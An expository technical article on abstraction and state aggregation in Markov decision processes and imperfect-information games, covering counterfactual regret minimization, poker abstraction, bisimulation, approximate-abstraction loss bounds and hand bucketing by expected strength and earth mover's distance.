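# Abstraction and Aggregation in Large Markov Decision Processes and Sequential Games

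## Markov decision processes, sequential games and why large ones need shrinking

In planning and game theory, abstraction means replacing a decision problem that is too large to solve with a smaller one that resembles it. An analyst treats several situations as one (aggregation) or leaves out some of the available moves, computes a good strategy for the reduced problem, and uses it in the original. The original is called the ground problem and the reduced version the abstract problem. Poker programs have depended on the method for more than twenty years. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) also lists uses in patrolling, computer billiards and simulated trading.

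### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent who makes a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π prescribes an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. For a policy that picks one action per state, this value satisfies

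V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

A machine earns 1 a day while it runs and breaks down on one day in ten. A broken machine earns nothing that day and works again the next. With γ = 0.9, the policy of running it without servicing has value V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 9.17. If the owner serviced the machine every day, it would earn only 0.8 a day but never break. That policy is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, so running the machine without servicing it is better.

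Suppose the owner now has thirty machines and one repair crew that can mend one machine a day. Because the machines share the crew, the owner has to plan for all of them together, and each state must record which machines are working. That makes 2^30 states, a little over a billion. Known algorithms solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number typically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation, as Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2024) point out in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*. If the thirty machines are identical, though, only the number of broken ones matters, so 31 states are enough.

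### Opponents and hidden information

A Markov game adds a second player. Both players see the state and choose actions at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum case, whatever one player receives the other loses. Ishibashi and colleagues use soccer as their example, since the value of a pass or tackle depends on the state of play and what the other side does. A Markov decision process is the special case in which only one player has choices to make. The second player changes what counts as a solution, because how good a policy is depends on the opponent.

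In Markov games, both players see everything that matters, but in card games, auctions and negotiations they do not. The usual model for these is the extensive-form game, a tree whose branches are the moves of the players and of chance, with a payoff to each player at every leaf. An information set is a group of positions in the tree that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards. A player who holds the queen may face a jack or a king. These are two positions in the tree but one information set, so the player has to bet with the same probability in both. A strategy is therefore a probability distribution over the legal moves for each information set, and Kuhn poker has twelve information sets.

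A game has perfect recall if every player remembers all of their own past observations and actions. Under imperfect recall, a player forgets some of them. This rarely happens in real games but can be useful in an abstract one, because forgetting old details allows finer distinctions about the present without making the abstraction larger.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent. This guarantee makes equilibrium the usual target for poker programs.

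Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than against equilibrium play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. At equilibrium both play heads half the time, and the value is zero. Suppose the matching player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The opponent's best response is always to show tails, which wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 40 per cent. The opponent then gains 0.2 units a round on average, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.2 units a round.

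However, the 60/40 player loses nothing against an opponent who plays 50/50. Match results can therefore hide a serious weakness, and if two strategies break even against each other, one may still be much farther from equilibrium than the other.

Published figures also follow different conventions. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, average the amounts the two players could gain by switching to a best response, so a 60/40 player paired with a 50/50 player scores 0.1. Ishibashi and colleagues use the duality gap, which adds the two gains, so the same pair scores 0.2.

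### Counterfactual regret minimization

An equilibrium can be computed by listing every deterministic strategy of each player in a table and solving the table by linear programming, but the table grows exponentially with the size of the game and is too large even for small games. Bowling and colleagues count more than 10^86 deterministic strategies in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and only 288 information sets. In the early 2000s, researchers brought to poker a better encoding of strategies that avoids this exponential growth. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, then became the dominant method.

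CFR is a form of repeated self-play in which both players begin with arbitrary strategies. On each pass, the algorithm computes the regret for each legal action at every information set, which is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there than by following the current strategy. It weights this regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that point if the player were trying to get there (hence "counterfactual"). It then adds up the regrets over all passes and applies regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret and drops any action whose total is negative. Accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. The 60/40 player from matching pennies, after a round against an opponent who shows tails, has a regret of 1.2 for tails and −0.8 for heads,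 and so switches to tails entirely. The opponent then has reason to move towards heads. The two strategies may keep shifting in response to each other for a long time, but their averages over all passes approach 50/50, and CFR returns the average strategy.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) can treat each information set on its own. If both players' average regret per pass is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of equilibrium. The bound on average regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of passes and rises in proportion to the number of information sets. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Memory usually runs out first, since standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at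 every information set, one for the accumulated regret and one for the average strategy.

### Texas hold'em and its size

Most experiments on abstraction in games use two-player (heads-up) Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards. Two compulsory bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three public cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage. A player may fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from private and public cards takes the pot. Limit hold'em fixes the size of the bets and caps the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any amount up to their whole stack of chips.

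*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact sizes for the versions of no-limit poker played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition and proposes a miniature game for testing. The memory column lists what standard CFR would need after merging hands that differ only in how the suits are named. A yottabyte is 10^24 bytes.

| Game | Game states | Information sets | Memory for CFR |
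|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature no-limit game: 20 cards, two rounds, $20 stacks | 3.3 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^9 | 7 gigabytes |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $400 stacks (2009) | 1.4 × 10^51 | 1.4 × 10^48 | 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $1,000 stacks (2007–2008) | 7.2 × 10^75 | 7.2 × 10^72 | 1.2 × 10^49 yottabytes |
| No-limit, $50–$100 blinds, $20,000 stacks (from 2010) | 6.3 × 10^164 | 6.4 × 10^161 | 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes |

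People usually mean the last game when they say that no-limit hold'em has about 10^165 nodes. Later writers sometimes swap the labels. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives 10^164 as the number of information sets, and *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10^161 as the size of the state space.

Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em, for practical purposes, with an improved version of CFR. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years, and compression reduced the storage to 11 terabytes. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who played perfectly against it for twelve hours a day over seventy years could not be statistically confident of having an edge. They needed to merge only hands that are equivalent by suit, which reduces the number of information sets to 1.4 × 10^13 without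 losing accuracy.

Nobody expects to do the same for the large no-limit game. It has about 10^147 times as many information sets as limit hold'em, and no plausible improvement in hardware would close that gap. Li and Huang still describe large games of this sort as intractable without simplification, even with the best current variants of CFR.

Much of this size, however, comes from fine distinctions between bet sizes. For the 2010 competition, the competitors chose to multiply the blinds and stacks by fifty. This kept the ratio of stack to blind at 200 and only gave players a finer choice of bet sizes, but it increased the number of game states by a factor of more than 10^113. Johanson doubts that a player with $20,000 benefits much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. If he is right, most of those states are near-copies of one another, and a much smaller game might preserve nearly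 everything that matters.

His counting method relies on the same kind of merging. A player's legal moves depend only on the chips left, the bet to match and whether a check is allowed, so he could pool all betting histories that agree on these and count the largest game in nearly two days, with about 400 million running totals. A player cannot pool histories so freely, because the way an opponent has bet is evidence about the opponent's cards, and a strategy that ignores it loses some value.

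### Shrink, solve, lift

Sandholm divides the standard procedure for solving large games into three stages. The analyst first builds a smaller, abstract game that is strategically similar to the original, or ground, game, then computes an approximate equilibrium of the abstract game, and finally maps the resulting strategy back to the ground game. This last stage is called lifting.

There are three main ways to shrink a large problem. State aggregation treats several states as one, so that a single decision rule covers them all. Information abstraction merges information sets, so that a player acts as if they knew less than they do. Action abstraction keeps only some of the legal actions, for instance a handful of bet sizes instead of thousands.

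Ishibashi and colleagues write the aggregation of a Markov decision process or Markov game as a function φ that assigns every ground state s to an abstract state φ(s). The abstract rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the ground states in each group. Lifting an abstract policy means taking, in each state s, the action that the policy assigns to φ(s). In the thirty-machine factory, φ(s) is the number of broken machines. That abstraction is lossless, because an optimal policy for the 31 abstract states is still optimal in the full problem when lifted. Most useful abstractions are lossy, and the value loss is the difference in expected reward between the best ground policy and the lifted policy.

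In hold'em the merged groups are called buckets, and analysts usually form them from an estimate of how likely a hand is to win. Lifting takes more work when the abstraction drops actions, because a real opponent may bet an amount that the small game does not contain, and the player then needs a rule for interpreting it. The reduced model restricts the opponent as well as the player, but a real opponent is not bound by those restrictions. Sandholm regards this as the basic reason abstraction is harder in games than in single-agent problems.

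Researchers also use abstraction for reasons other than size. Some solution methods require a finite set of actions, so analysts must discretise games like billiards before applying them. Other games exist only as simulators that researchers can play but not write down. Sandholm adds that every game model of a real situation is already an abstraction, and that without some link between coarseness and quality, nobody could know what we can learn about reality from such a model.

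A strategy that nearly solves the small game can still play the large one badly. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten buckets per betting round, which cut limit hold'em from 3.2 × 10^14 information sets to 5.7 × 10^7, a factor of more than five million. Two billion iterations of CFR, run in under two weeks on four processors, produced a strategy with an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the abstract game, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. At the time, nobody could compute the strategy's exploitability in the full game. Researchers later computed full-game exploitability for Hyperborean 2007, a program that the same University of Alberta group had built with a variant of CFR and entered in that year's competition. Bowling and colleagues report that it lost only about 27 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Cepheus, but would have lost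 298 to a best-responding opponent free to use the whole game.

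## Merging states in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has only one player, so no opponent can exploit what a merged model leaves out. Any value the lifted policy loses comes from the merging itself, which makes the loss much easier to bound.

### The map and the weights

Besides the map φ from ground states to groups, an analyst who merges states has to choose a set of weights ω, which fix how much each ground state counts within its group. The weights can be any numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 in every group. For action a in group g, the abstract reward is then

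R̄(g, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a), summed over the states s in g,

and the abstract probability of moving to group g′ is

P̄(g′ | g, a) = Σ ω(s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over s in g and s′ in g′.

These averages define an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer states, which any standard method can solve.

Suppose the factory owner stops recording whether a running machine is new or old. A new machine breaks down on 5 days in 100 and an old one on 15. If the two states are weighted equally, the abstract machine breaks down on 10 days in 100. If the new state has weight 0.8 and the old state 0.2, it breaks down on 7. Neither rate matches a real machine, but a plan based on the abstract machine may still be good, depending on how similar the merged states are.

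### Five meanings of "the same"

Most ways of comparing states use action values. The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when behaviour afterwards is optimal, so the best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals into one framework with five criteria for merging states. The strictest is bisimulation, or sameness of the model. Under the definition in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), merged states must have, for every action, the same reward and the same total probability of moving into each group. They may still lead to different ground states within a group.

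A looser criterion requires only that every action has the same value in both states, whatever policy the agent follows later. Suppose one state always leads to a reward of 5, and another leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The outcome probabilities differ, but the expected reward is 5 in both, whatever the agent does later.

An even looser criterion merges states that have the same optimal action values. If one state leads to an automatic payment of 5 and another leads to a choice between 5 and nothing, a careless policy would do worse from the second state. An optimal policy does equally well from both, so an analyst may merge them.

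The last two criteria concern only the best action. Under the stricter one, merged states must share the best action and its value, but the values of their other actions may differ. Under the loosest, they need only share the best action. States that meet one criterion also meet every looser one, except that the criterion on the model implies the one on the values of all policies only if those policies treat merged states alike.

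In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise what each criterion preserves in planning, where the algorithm solves a known abstract model, and in Q-learning, where an agent learns by trial. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

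| Merged states share | Planning in the merged problem | Q-learning in the merged problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Optimal after lifting | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal after lifting | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal after lifting | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal after lifting | May never settle unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the policy it yields is optimal |
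| Best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

When states share a best action, a merged rule can prescribe it in all of them, but merging can still distort the earlier decisions that lead to those states. Suppose a corridor has two doors. Opening the left door gives a reward of −1 and leads to a room with a prize of 10, while opening the right door gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room with a prize of 2. The best action in either room is to pick up the prize, so the loosest criterion allows merging the rooms. Both doors then lead to the same abstract room, worth 6 with equal weights, and the right door looks better. The lifted policy earns 2 instead of 9, ignoring discounting. A Q-learning agent makes the same mistake because it keeps a single estimate for both rooms, and the left door looks worse by 1 whatever that estimate is.

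If the criterion also requires the best action to have the same value across merged states, the two rooms stay separate. Inferior actions may still have different values in merged states, so the agent's estimate for such an action is a mixture of those values, which shifts whenever the agent changes how often it visits each state. Q-learning's estimates may therefore not converge, even though it ends up choosing good actions.

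Walsh and colleagues measured how much each criterion reduces the number of states in a small grid world with four state variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter, where the colour and the counter each take d values. The number of states grows with d² without merging, and with d when states are merged by optimal action values. Under both criteria based on the best action, it doesn't depend on d. The loosest criterion also discards one of the coordinates, but planning with the remaining variables gives a suboptimal policy. They add that this criterion may still suit policy search, which compares whole policies without estimating the values of states.

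All the criteria that rely on optimal values are somewhat circular, since anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the problem. Walsh and colleagues answer that computing these values can still be worthwhile across a family of problems. Their algorithm solves several small sample problems, finds the state variables that matter in at least one of them, and ignores the rest in a larger target problem from the same family. The guarantees hold when there are many samples. With few samples or an unusual target, the algorithm may drop a variable that matters in the target.

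### Homomorphism and the relabelling of actions

Reducing the thirty-machine factory to 31 states depends on how the owner's actions are named. If the actions are "mend machine 1", "mend machine 2" and so on, a day with only machine 3 broken and a day with only machine 7 broken are not bisimilar, because "mend machine 3" helps on the first day and does nothing on the second. The two days match only if the owner renames the actions "mend a broken machine" and "mend nothing".

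A homomorphism of Markov decision processes allows this renaming. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) developed the framework from older work on finite automata. A homomorphism maps ground states to abstract states and, separately for each ground state, maps its actions to abstract actions. After the relabelling, rewards and total probabilities of moving into each group must match exactly, as in bisimulation. Bisimulation is the special case in which every action keeps its name. To lift an abstract policy, the agent takes any ground action that maps to the chosen abstract action. For the factory, this reduces 2^30 states with thirty repair actions each to 31 states with two actions.

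### From "the same" to "within ε"

Exact matches are rare outside tidy examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random problems with 100 states and three actions and found no two states with identical optimal action values, so exact merging saved nothing. They therefore introduced a tolerance ε. An analyst may merge two states if, for every action, their optimal action values differ by at most ε. Abel and colleagues proved that, from any starting state and with any choice of weights, the value loss of the lifted policy is at most

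2εη, where η = 1/(1 − γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The bound on the loss is 800ε, which is 8 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.025 the bound reaches 20, the most any policy could lose, so it is uninformative.

An abstract action value averages over states whose true values lie within ε of one another, so one round of averaging is off by at most ε for any of them. The abstract model averages again at every later step, but discounting shrinks each later error by a further factor of γ. The total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Abel and colleagues prove this bound rigorously by induction on T, using a hybrid process that follows the abstract model for T steps and the ground model afterwards.

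The agent then picks the action with the highest abstract value. At worst, that value is too high by ε/(1 − γ) and the abstract value of the action that is actually best is too low by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Since the agent may make such a mistake at every step, summing the discounted losses multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the theorem. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the error in the abstract values is at most 0.2, the loss from one choice at most 0.4, and the total loss at most 8.

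Abel and colleagues also prove bounds for three other kinds of similarity by reducing each to similarity of optimal action values. One of these groups states whose rewards and probabilities of moving into each group differ by at most ε. This is the approximate version of bisimulation, and an analyst can check it without solving the problem first. Its guarantee is much weaker because small errors in the probabilities can add up over many possible destinations. Here η = (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states. For a problem with 626 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about two millionths.

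The remaining two criteria compare the relative sizes of action values within a state, using a Boltzmann or a multinomial distribution over the actions. They allow states to be merged when the proportions agree but the magnitudes differ, though the theorem assumes a limit on the difference in magnitude. The Boltzmann bound is less well supported because its published derivation replaces eˣ with 1 + x, which is accurate only for small x, and then drops the error terms, although action values can reach 20 when γ = 0.95.

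### How loose the bound is in practice

Abel and colleagues tested merging states with similar optimal action values on five small problems with γ = 0.95. They solved each problem first, then merged states greedily in random order and weighted all states in a group equally. Because they needed the solution before merging, the experiments measure how much a problem could be compressed, not how much work the compression saves.

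In Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the top row, so all the cells in a row are equivalent. Merging them reduces 40 states to 10 without any loss of value, and a wider grid would still need only 10. In the Taxi problem, which has 626 states and asks the agent to deliver a passenger, merging at ε between 0.02 and 0.025 removed states without reducing the value, although the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that tolerance. Above 0.025 the value fell steeply. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent earns nothing once the merged problem lacks a fact needed to reach the goal. In the random problems the value declined smoothly, since they have many near-optimal policies and others remain when one is lost.

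*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to policies that depend on a state only through a few yes-or-no features that people can understand. States with the same feature values form one group, so choosing the features means choosing a state abstraction. The paper uses ε-similar action values to obtain its guarantees.

### When merging costs half the value

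Merging states can halve the value of a policy even in a problem with two states. Suppose a fair coin puts an agent in state A or state B every day. In A, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, and in B the rewards are reversed. An agent that can tell the states apart gets a reward of 1 every day, for a total discounted value of 20 at γ = 0.95. If an analyst merges A and B with equal weights, both actions have an abstract reward of 0.5. Whichever action the abstract policy picks, the lifted policy is right half the time and has an average value of 10.

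The loss from merging is much larger than the difference in action values suggests. In state A, "left" is worth 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20 and "right" is worth 19, since after one mistake an optimal agent goes back to earning 1 a day. The merged states therefore differ by 1 in every action value, a twentieth of the total. But the merged policy cannot go back to optimal play. It makes the mistake on half of all days, so it earns an average of half a unit a day, for a total value of 10. This loss is consistent with the theorem, whose bound at ε = 1 is 800, too large to be useful. The abstract model also correctly predicts the value of 10, so an analyst who checked the prediction against results would find perfect agreement and no sign that 20 was available.

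### Why the merged process is no longer Markov

Suppose now that A and B alternate, with no coin involved. A policy that assigns one action to the merged state still earns about half the possible reward. An agent with a memory earns 19.5 out of 20 on average, because it can tell from the first reward which state it was in and then alternate correctly between "left" and "right".

Merging states makes the past matter as well as the present, because the past is evidence about which state in the group the agent is in. The sequence of groups keeps the Markov property only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each other group, which is the transition half of bisimulation. The abstract model built from φ and ω is a Markov decision process by construction, but in general it does not accurately describe the process the agent faces.

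That process is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state. Here the agent observes φ(s) but not s. An ideal agent would keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every observation. The weights ω serve as a belief that is never updated. Treating whole histories as states could restore accuracy, but there are far more histories than states, and merging was meant to make the problem smaller.

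Merging states can break the Markov property without reducing the value the agent can achieve. If the merged states have the same optimal action values, history may reveal which one the agent is in, but knowing this would not change what it should do. Abel and colleagues note that Hutter had earlier proved the same bound for states with similar action values in a setting beyond Markov decision processes. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) continues in this direction and argues that the usual requirement that the abstract problem be Markov makes it much larger than necessary.

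### Choosing the weights

The theorem of Abel and colleagues holds for any weights, but the weights can still greatly affect the value obtained within its guarantee. Suppose the coin in the example is biased, and state A occurs on nine days in ten. An analyst who weights the states 0.9 and 0.1 will choose "left" and keep a value of 18 out of 20. An analyst who wrongly gives B the larger weight will choose "right" and keep 2.

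Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, showed how large the effect can be. The method stores one value estimate for each group. On every pass, it computes a new value for each ground state by looking one step ahead in the true model, then replaces the values in each group with their weighted average. Once the estimates converge, the agent uses them to choose actions by looking one step ahead, so it can take different actions in two states of the same group, which the lifted policies above cannot do.

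Let δ be the smallest error achievable when one number must represent all the optimal values in a group. If the analyst fixes the weights in advance, the value loss per period is at most 4γδ/(1 − γ), which is 76δ at γ = 0.95 and 396δ at γ = 0.99. Van Roy proves that no better bound holds in general. If the weights instead match how often the resulting policy visits each state in the long run, the loss is at most 2γδ, which is less than 2δ however close γ is to 1. The first bound applies to the maximum loss over all states and the second to the average loss over the states that the policy visits, but these two measures of loss become comparable as γ approaches 1.

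Van Roy's example shows where the difference comes from. Most odd-numbered states give the agent a one-time reward of −2 and lead to state 1, where it can stay with reward 0. Most even-numbered states give a one-time reward of 2 and lead to state 2. From state 2, the agent can move to state 1 with reward 0 or stay with a negative reward, so moving is optimal. A tiny chance of a random restart keeps every state reachable. The aggregation puts all odd states in one group and all even states in another. A single value per group can be within 1 of every optimal value in that group, so δ = 1.

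With equal weights and many states, the toll states have most of the weight in the odd group. The merged model sends the agent from the odd group back into the odd group and charges the toll each time, although in the real problem the agent pays only once. At γ = 0.95 the odd group seems to be worth −40, and by the same mistake the even group seems to be worth 40. An agent in state 2 will then pay any fee up to 76 every period, forever, to avoid a free move. If the weights match long-run visits, states 1 and 2 get nearly all the weight, because the agent spends nearly all its time there. Both groups then have a value close to zero, and the agent takes the free move.

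These weights and the policy depend on each other, and a consistent pair may not exist. Van Roy guarantees that one exists by having the agent choose at random some of the time, but knew of no algorithm that was certain to find it. Temporal-difference learning, in which an agent updates its estimates for the states it visits, uses such weights automatically and has the better bound whenever it converges. The problem is harder in a game, because the opponent also influences which states come up.

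An analyst can also avoid choosing weights by keeping a range for each abstract reward and transition probability, then computing lower and upper bounds on the value. Abel and colleagues describe earlier work by Dean and co-workers that does this. In the two-state example, the reward for either action would range from 0 to 1. The analyst would see from this wide range that the merge had removed information the agent needed.

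### Preserving averages of values

Bisimulation and homomorphism require each merged state to behave identically to the others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, consider that too restrictive for most applications and require the abstraction to be correct only on average. In their framework, an abstract state is a probability distribution over ground states. Ordinary weighted groups of states are the special case in which these distributions do not overlap.

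Once the agent fixes a policy, the ground problem becomes a Markov chain, a process with transitions and rewards but no choices. Zhao and colleagues call an abstract chain homomorphic to it under two conditions. First, the abstract reward must be the weighted average of the ground rewards. Second, if the agent starts from the distribution over ground states that an abstract state stands for and takes one step in the ground problem, the resulting distribution must equal the mixture of abstract states given by the abstract chain's transition probabilities. The value of each abstract state is then exactly the weighted average of the ground values. If this holds for every ground policy, the best policy in the abstract problem is also best in the ground problem.

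Zhao and colleagues prove that it does hold if every transition distribution in the ground problem is a linear combination of the distributions that define the abstract states. The number of abstract states needed therefore depends on the number of independent transition distributions, and mixtures of them require no additional states. If every action in a problem leads to distribution k₁, distribution k₂ or an even mixture of both, two abstract states are enough. According to Zhao and colleagues, a homomorphism in Ravindran's sense needs at least three.

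They call their condition strictly weaker than bisimulation, but Upworld is a counterexample. Every move in that grid leads to one definite cell, and any of the 40 cells can be the destination. The 40 resulting distributions, each concentrated on a different cell, are linearly independent, so the condition requires 40 abstract states where bisimulation requires 10. It requires more because it must hold for every ground policy, including those that act differently in cells of the same row, while bisimulation only has to work for policies that treat merged cells alike. The new condition helps when transitions are random and draw on a few common patterns, but not in deterministic problems where every state is reachable.

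When the condition fails, Zhao and colleagues show that a policy's performance in the ground problem is at least its performance in the abstract problem minus a mismatch term divided by 1 − γ. One of their two algorithms uses this lower bound as its objective and adjusts the policy and the abstract states together. Analysts used earlier bounds only to assess a given grouping of states. In tests on weakly coupled decision processes, a maze of four rooms and queueing networks, Zhao and colleagues report policies of competitive quality and faster training than with classical aggregation methods.

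Evaluating a policy exactly takes on the order of |S|³ operations in the ground problem and |U||S|² + |U|³ with |U| abstract states. With 1,000 ground states and 50 abstract ones, the second count is about one-twentieth of the first. But the algorithm still needs the complete table of ground transitions, and the policy it improves has a separate rule for every ground state. For the factory with a billion states, |S|² alone exceeds 10^18.

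## Grouping private information in games of hidden information

In poker, merging information sets usually means treating different cards as if they were the same, while the player still remembers every bet.

### Merging without loss

Poker does not rank the suits, so before the flop the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades. The 1,326 possible starting hands therefore fall into 169 classes: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits. After the flop, any renaming of suits must apply to the player's hand and the shared cards together. Ace-king of hearts on a flop with two hearts is equivalent to ace-king of spades on the same flop with hearts and spades swapped, but not to ace-king of spades on the original flop, where only hearts can easily make a flush.

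GameShrink, an algorithm by Gilpin and Sandholm, finds such equivalences automatically. It works on the tree of possible deals, which is much smaller than the game tree because it leaves out the betting. It first treats two complete deals as equivalent if every way the game can end gives the same payoffs in both. It then works backwards, treating two earlier deals as equivalent if it can pair off the cards that might follow them so that each pair leads to equivalent deals. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that any equilibrium of the merged game is, after lifting, an equilibrium of the original. The proof covers games where players see each other's moves and the hidden cards determine how the players rank at the end.

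Gilpin and Sandholm tested GameShrink on Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with one private card per player, two public cards and three rounds of betting. Its tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and linear programming could then handle games with about a million. Earlier researchers had settled for a lossy abstraction of the game. After reducing it with GameShrink, Gilpin and Sandholm solved the original game exactly.

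Texas hold'em has too little exact symmetry for merging equivalent hands to be enough. Four suits can be renamed in only 24 ways, so suit symmetry reduces the number of card combinations by at most a factor of 24. On the river, a player may see any of 1,326 × 19,600 × 47 × 46 combinations of private and public cards, or about 56 billion. Merging those that differ only by a renaming of suits leaves 2,428,287,420. A similar reduction helped Bowling and colleagues solve limit hold'em, but it makes no practical difference to a no-limit game with 10^161 information sets.

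Exact merging also shows only whether two hands are equivalent, not how different they are, as Fu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction*. To shrink the game further, an analyst needs a measure of similarity to choose which hands to merge next.

### Bucketing as clustering

Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, treat lossy merging as a clustering problem. They describe the method behind the versions of Hyperborean that entered competitions from 2010. It has five steps:

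1. Describe every combination of private and public cards by one or more numbers, called features.
2. Choose a distance, which is a rule for calculating how different two combinations are from their features.
3. Run k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places k centres, assigns each combination to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The groups are the buckets.
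4. Solve the abstract game with CFR.
5. Lift the solution. In a real hand, the program looks up the bucket that contains its cards and bets with that bucket's probabilities.

The third step takes a lot of computation because there are so many combinations. On the river, it has to sort 2.4 billion of them into anywhere from a thousand to a million buckets. Johanson and colleagues use a version of k-means that skips many distance calculations, and they run it several times with different starting centres because the result depends on them.

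The methods differ mainly in the first two steps. In early programs, experts chose the groups by hand, and some recent systems use a language model to name the features, but most work uses some version of hand strength.

### Expected strength

On the river, a hand's strength is its probability of beating a random opposing hand. Earlier in the game, its expected strength is the average of this probability over all the public cards that may still come. An analyst can sort hands by expected strength and divide them into buckets of equal size.

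Expected strength doesn't show how much a hand's strength may change. Suppose one hand will have a strength of 0.5 whatever cards come, while another will end up at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected strength of 0.5, but only the player with the second hand will learn from later cards whether to continue. Averaging the square of the strength partly fixes this, giving 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second. From 2007 to 2009, Hyperborean combined the two measures. A typical ten-bucket version first divided hands into five groups by expected squared strength, then split each group in two by expected strength.

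### Histograms and earth mover's distance

Johanson and colleagues describe each hand more fully, with a histogram of the strengths it may have at the end. They compare histograms by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Turning the steady hand's histogram into the volatile hand's means moving half the probability from 0.5 to 0 and the other half to 1. Each half moves 0.5, so the distance is 0.5, although the averages are equal. A distance that compared only the heights of the bars would not account for how far the probability had to move.

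One example uses four poker starting hands. A pair of fours has an expected strength of 0.570, and a jack and ten of the same suit have 0.575. A pair of sixes has 0.633, and a king and queen of the same suit have 0.634.

| Hands compared | Difference in expected strength | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of fours, jack-ten suited | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| Pair of sixes, king-queen suited | 0.001 | 5.286 |
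| Pair of fours, pair of sixes | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| Jack-ten suited, king-queen suited | 0.059 | 3.103 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. With two buckets, grouping by expected strength puts the fours with jack-ten and the sixes with king-queen, while grouping by earth mover's distance puts the two pairs in one bucket and the two suited hands in the other. The second grouping makes more sense for betting, because the small pairs usually stay close to their average strength, while the suited hands become either strong or weak as the public cards appear.

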